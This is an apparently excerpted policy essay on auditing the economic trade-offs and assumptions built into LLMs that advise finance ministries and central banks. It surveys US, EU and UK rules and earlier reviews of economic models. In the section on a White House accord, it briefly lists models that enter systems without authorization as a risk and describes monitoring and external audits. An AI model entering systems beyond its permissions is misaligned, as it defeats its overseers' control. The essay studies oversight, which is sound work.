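The main rules on government AI in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not require anyone to measure the assumptions in an AI's economic advice. Some of these rules would help a ministry do this by entitling it to documents, tests or notice of changes. Past reviews of economic models suggest who could carry out an audit and what it might change.

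### American procurement rules

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards a dogma. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

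The word "intentionally" excludes most embedded assumptions. In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-4o mini in effect treated a one-point drop in the Gini coefficient as worth about 12 extra points on the debt ratio, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI chose that figure. A vendor could therefore comply with the order and still sell an adviser whose trade-offs no minister would accept. The truth-seeking principle is more relevant to economics, since an adviser arguably violates it by stating a fiscal multiplier of 0.5 without mentioning that estimates vary.

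The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgments, for example in the model's standing instructions or test results. For economic advice, disclosure is more useful than neutrality, because no adviser can rank two budgets without weighting their outcomes. If a vendor said its model treats one point of unemployment as worth six points of debt, a ministry could check the claim and decide whether it agreed with that weighting.

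The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into purchasing rules in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Vendors must supply at least a use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a "card" that typically summarises the model's training, risks and test scores. An agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, any changes a reseller has made, and bias-test methods and results. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

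Even a treasury that asked for everything on this list would learn little about goal weights. OMB's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, much like Anthropic's test of even-handedness, and such tests don't measure those weights. The rules clearly cover the US Treasury. They also cover "independent establishments", but neither the order nor the memo mentions the Federal Reserve.

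In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier OMB memo required independent evaluation of AI purchases. The new one doesn't repeat this requirement, but it may still apply because OMB describes the two memos as complementary. Hickok also objects that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, although most of the leading developers already had contracts. xAI's contract, for example, began in September 2025 and runs for 18 months.

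The rules have since diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many federal purchases, issued its own contract clause in October 2026. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In the final version, the GSA mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asked contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon kept the original language. Its purchasing templates, issued the same month, put both principles into contracts, and it called compliance mandatory in the accompanying memo (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

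The GSA clause may be the more useful of the two for an assumption audit. It lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government". Those tests could include a choice experiment on unemployment and debt. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. But a vendor might not think a new weight on inflation does either. The clause applies where an LLM is a material feature of the product and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, so the wording may change again.

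### The White House accord

Six companies have separately promised to hire outside auditors. In September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems without authorization.

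Under the accord, AI companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord also covers "alignment", which broadly means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. An ambitious auditor could argue that this includes goal weights, but nothing obliges auditors to look at them, so they are unlikely to examine economic advice.

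### The European Union's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act requires risk management, data governance and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. In *High-risk AI systems*, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur lists eight areas in which a standalone system can qualify, which include policing, education and employment but not macroeconomic policy.

The closest area is access to public benefits, but it covers only decisions about individual people, according to the text of the Act reproduced in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission gives the example of a system that decides who receives unemployment benefit. The Act would therefore impose strict duties on such a system, but not on one that advises a finance minister to cut the benefit for everyone. Another area covers democratic processes, but only attempts to influence elections and referendums.

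Even for the listed uses, the EU has postponed the Act's duties by 16 months, to December 2027 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models according to the models' capabilities (European Parliament 2025, *AI Act*), but those duties do not include testing a model's economic priorities.

### British guidance on government analysis

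British rules come closer, although they are guidance, not legislation. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies should publish a record of tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect it. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. A system that helped the Treasury choose between tax rises would seem to qualify, but a chatbot that one official uses for ideas probably would not. The record covers the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight, though a department can complete it without testing any goal weights.

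The Aqua Book, the government's guide to producing sound analysis, applies to economic advice whatever tool produces it. It grew out of expensive errors in the government's calculations for a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line, including confusion between figures that allowed for inflation and figures that did not. The government cancelled the competition in 2012 after finding the errors. Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed how departments checked the models behind important decisions. His 2013 report recommended that each such model have a named senior owner and that departments publish lists of them. The Aqua Book followed in 2015.

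It separates verification (whether a calculation does what its designer intended) from validation (whether the calculation suits the question). It calls for a reviewer who did not do the analysis. It also calls for analysts to record their assumptions, so a department that followed it strictly would have to run something like an assumption audit before using an LLM to rank policies.

### Earlier reviews of economic models

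The closest precedent for auditing several advisers at once is the Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau, which the economist Kenneth Wallis ran with public research funding at the University of Warwick from 1983 until it closed in 1999. The Treasury, the Bank of England and several research institutes gave it copies of their economic models, and its staff ran the same experiments on each, such as a rise in government spending. When the results differed, they looked for the equations responsible. Politicians could then see that a dispute about stimulus came from different assumptions about, say, how quickly wages adjust. The bureau didn't have to decide which model was right, and its work did not make the models agree.

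The Bank of England commissioned a different kind of review after inflation rose far above its forecasts in 2021 and 2022. It asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to examine how it makes and uses forecasts. In April 2024 he reported that the Bank's errors were similar to those of its peers, but that its software was out of date and its main economic model had serious weaknesses. He made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank replace or overhaul the model and publish alternative scenarios. The Bank accepted them, dropped the fan charts it had used to show uncertainty, and began publishing scenarios. Bernanke had access to staff and internal records, which an outside tester of a commercial LLM would not have.

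Banks' own models have faced regular checks for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator told banks to keep a list of their models, compare predictions with outcomes, and subject each model to "effective challenge" by people with the knowledge and authority to force changes. The guidance advised against reviewers whose pay or promotion depended on approving the model. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with a version that excludes generative AI, including LLMs. Neither version covers advice given to the regulators themselves.

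### Who could carry out an audit

A finance ministry knows its own priorities, but it may be reluctant to fail a product it has chosen. The developer knows the model best but has an interest in a good result. An outside auditor that the developer pays has a weaker form of the same conflict. National audit offices and independent fiscal watchdogs are better placed politically, although a watchdog that publishes its own forecasts would be tempted to use them as the benchmark.

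It is probably best to split the work between the minister, who would declare the acceptable trade-offs, and a public body modelled on the Warwick bureau, which would measure how far each AI adviser departs from them. One body could run the same scenarios on every leading model and publish the results, so that each ministry had to test only its own instructions and documents. For a central bank, whoever sets the mandate would have to set the range of acceptable trade-offs, because a bank that set its own range could choose one that fits the adviser it already has.

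### Different models, different readings of one policy

The strongest evidence that the choice of vendor can change policy analysis comes from Carvão, Adler and colleagues' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026). They gave commercial models the same instructions and scoring guide, and had them score how far each of 91 AI policies concerned national security, safety, civil rights, competition and economic resilience. They then repeated the exercise on 883 more documents.

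One of their examples is a Biden-era rule, since revoked, on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. When asked simply what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described a national security document. When given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance duties and audit mechanisms, while Grok still focused mainly on export controls. Across the collection, Grok gave a single dimension more than 80% of the weight in over a third of cases. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify that a policy had several goals.

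Carvão and colleagues can't say whether training, product design or standing instructions cause the difference. It is also unclear which reading is better, since a model that finds five goals in every document may be giving weight to trivial ones. The documents concern AI governance, so the figures don't carry over to budgets, though the mechanism could. If one model summarises a benefits bill as deficit reduction and another adds that it raises poverty, a minister who reads only the first summary may never ask about poverty.

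The result suggests that an agency should test models on its own kind of document before procuring one, and test again after updates. Carvão and colleagues advise agencies to record the model, its version, the prompts and any validation. Keeping these records would take little effort, and without them a later investigator could not tell whether a change in advice came from new evidence or a new vendor.

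### Five ways to control an adviser

Testing an adviser before use can find a wrong weight before it affects anyone. Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who agreed that AI systems need independent evaluation and that agencies should deal with risks before deployment. Critics reply that tests delay useful tools and that a pass may create false confidence. The risk of false confidence is the more serious objection and is a reason to treat a pass as permission for particular tasks only, but it does not make buying an untested adviser safer.

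Supporters of neutrality by contract can answer that vendors respond to money, and that a contract gives a ministry a remedy. The American order, for instance, makes the vendor pay for removing a model that breaks the terms. Neutrality is also a reasonable demand of a tool that summarises a debate, though less reasonable for one that recommends a budget. OMB accepts that the importance of each principle depends on the job, and notes that neutrality is likely to matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A contract for an economic adviser should therefore specify an acceptable range of trade-offs.

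In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) argues that central banks should trace AI's part in their decisions. Mustacchi finds limited comfort in the usual reassurance that AI only supports decisions people make, because a system that influences which risks a bank considers has already shaped the reasoning. Where AI plays a material role, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. Mustacchi does not ask banks to publish every output, but argues that independent central banks need this record more than other institutions do because voters can't remove the people who set interest rates.

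Such a record would supply the evidence now missing on whether a chatbot has ever changed a fiscal or monetary decision. It would also help later researchers, much as dated forecasts helped Blanchard and Leigh. But even a perfect record of who approved a forecast wouldn't show that the forecast assumed the wrong multiplier. Someone must also decide which uses are material, and officials who dislike the paperwork may use a chatbot on their own phones instead. Tracing where the advice went therefore works best alongside an audit that tests what the adviser tends to assume.

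A fourth approach is to consult several models with declared differences. Suppose a minister thinks that one point of unemployment is worth between 4 and 8 points of debt. One adviser uses 4 and another uses 8. A programme that lowers unemployment by half a point is worth 2 points of debt to the first and 4 to the second:

| Debt the programme adds | Adviser using 4 | Adviser using 8 | What the minister learns |
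|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Adopt | Adopt | The exact weight doesn't matter |
| 3 points | Reject | Adopt | The decision depends on the weight |
| 4.5 points | Reject | Reject | The exact weight doesn't matter |

This puts the political choice in front of the minister only when it matters. But both advisers may believe that the programme lowers unemployment by half a point. If the true effect is zero, they will agree on the first programme and both be wrong. The ministry also has to check that each adviser applies its declared weight.

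The most cautious approach is to confine models to narrow technical tasks. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes a test for choosing those tasks. Agencies should not use an LLM where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can quickly check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but not whether it is consistent with every relevant precedent. By this test, a model could extract unemployment figures from 50 reports, since staff can check a sample. It should not be the only source for an estimate of how a tax reform will affect jobs in three years.

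Even narrow tasks can carry assumptions. A model that sorts public comments on a budget treats some as significant, and readers of the summary will not see the rest. Ascher suggests trying such tools on past cases that staff have already handled, which would catch some omissions. Limiting models strictly to narrow tasks also gives up benefits, because a model may find an option that nobody in the ministry had considered. Letting it suggest options while staff estimate and rank them would keep much of that benefit.

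### Objections to auditing

Critics can fairly object that no neutral benchmark exists, since economists disagree about multipliers and voters disagree about how much inequality matters. But an audit of goal weights needs only a declared benchmark. An adviser that treats a point of unemployment as worth nine points of debt could fail under one government and pass under its successor, and both results would be correct. For causal beliefs, the auditors can use the range of published estimates and mark an adviser down only if it goes outside that range without a good reason. The choice of scenarios is harder to defend. If the testers vary unemployment, inflation and debt but not regional inequality, the audit will miss a model that ignores poor regions. Letting opposition parties and outside economists add scenarios would help, but the list would still be incomplete.

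A related worry is that the auditor's politics will replace the model's. The only dogma the American order names is "diversity, equity and inclusion", so an agency could enforce neutrality against one side's ideas and overlook the other's. GSA's right to test for any factor the government chooses could help a ministry find a model's hidden weights, but could also help it reject a model for predicting that a favoured tax cut will lose revenue. Keeping goals separate from facts offers some protection. An elected government is entitled to set the weights, but it shouldn't be able to set the multiplier, which is a matter of evidence. Publication also helps, because opponents can rerun the scenarios and show if the benchmark is unreasonable. Neither safeguard would stop a government determined to buy a model that agrees with it, but both would make that easier to see.

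Audits might also entrench orthodoxy. Forecasters in 2010 broadly agreed on multipliers that turned out to be far too low, and a strict audit would have penalised an adviser who dissented. This is a good reason not to fail an AI adviser automatically for unusual causal beliefs. When a model gave strange answers, the Warwick bureau investigated why instead of rejecting the model. Similarly, an AI adviser that predicts a multiplier of 1.6 where most studies find 0.5 should have to show what conditions would produce it, such as interest rates already near zero, so that staff can judge the explanation. Skipping the audit would not free the ministry from orthodoxy either, since models learn much of it from their training text.

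Frequent updates weaken an audit. If full testing takes a month and the vendor changes the model every two months, the ministry spends half its time relying on a version that nobody has finished checking. GSA's seven-day notice would not solve this, because the contractor may give it after the change. Keeping the older version until the new one has passed is safer, but the older version may be less accurate, and the vendor will eventually stop supporting it. Where keeping it isn't practical, the ministry can limit the new version to tasks that staff verify themselves.

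The last objection is that human advisers face no such test. Nobody makes a treasury economist answer 900 scenarios before drafting a memo, and economists have misled governments badly. Ascher points out that the risks of relying on an LLM exist in every hierarchical workplace, where senior officials have always delegated to people who make mistakes. But some human advisers do face scrutiny. Rate-setters publish their votes, and legislators can question them about their reasons. A minister can learn over several years that one economist always worries about debt. A single economist seldom advises the treasury, the central bank and the prime minister's office at once, as one popular model could.

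The comparison still supports the modest step of having a ministry's senior economists answer the same scenarios as the model. The ministry might find that its economists' answers differ from the minister's views more than the model's answers do.
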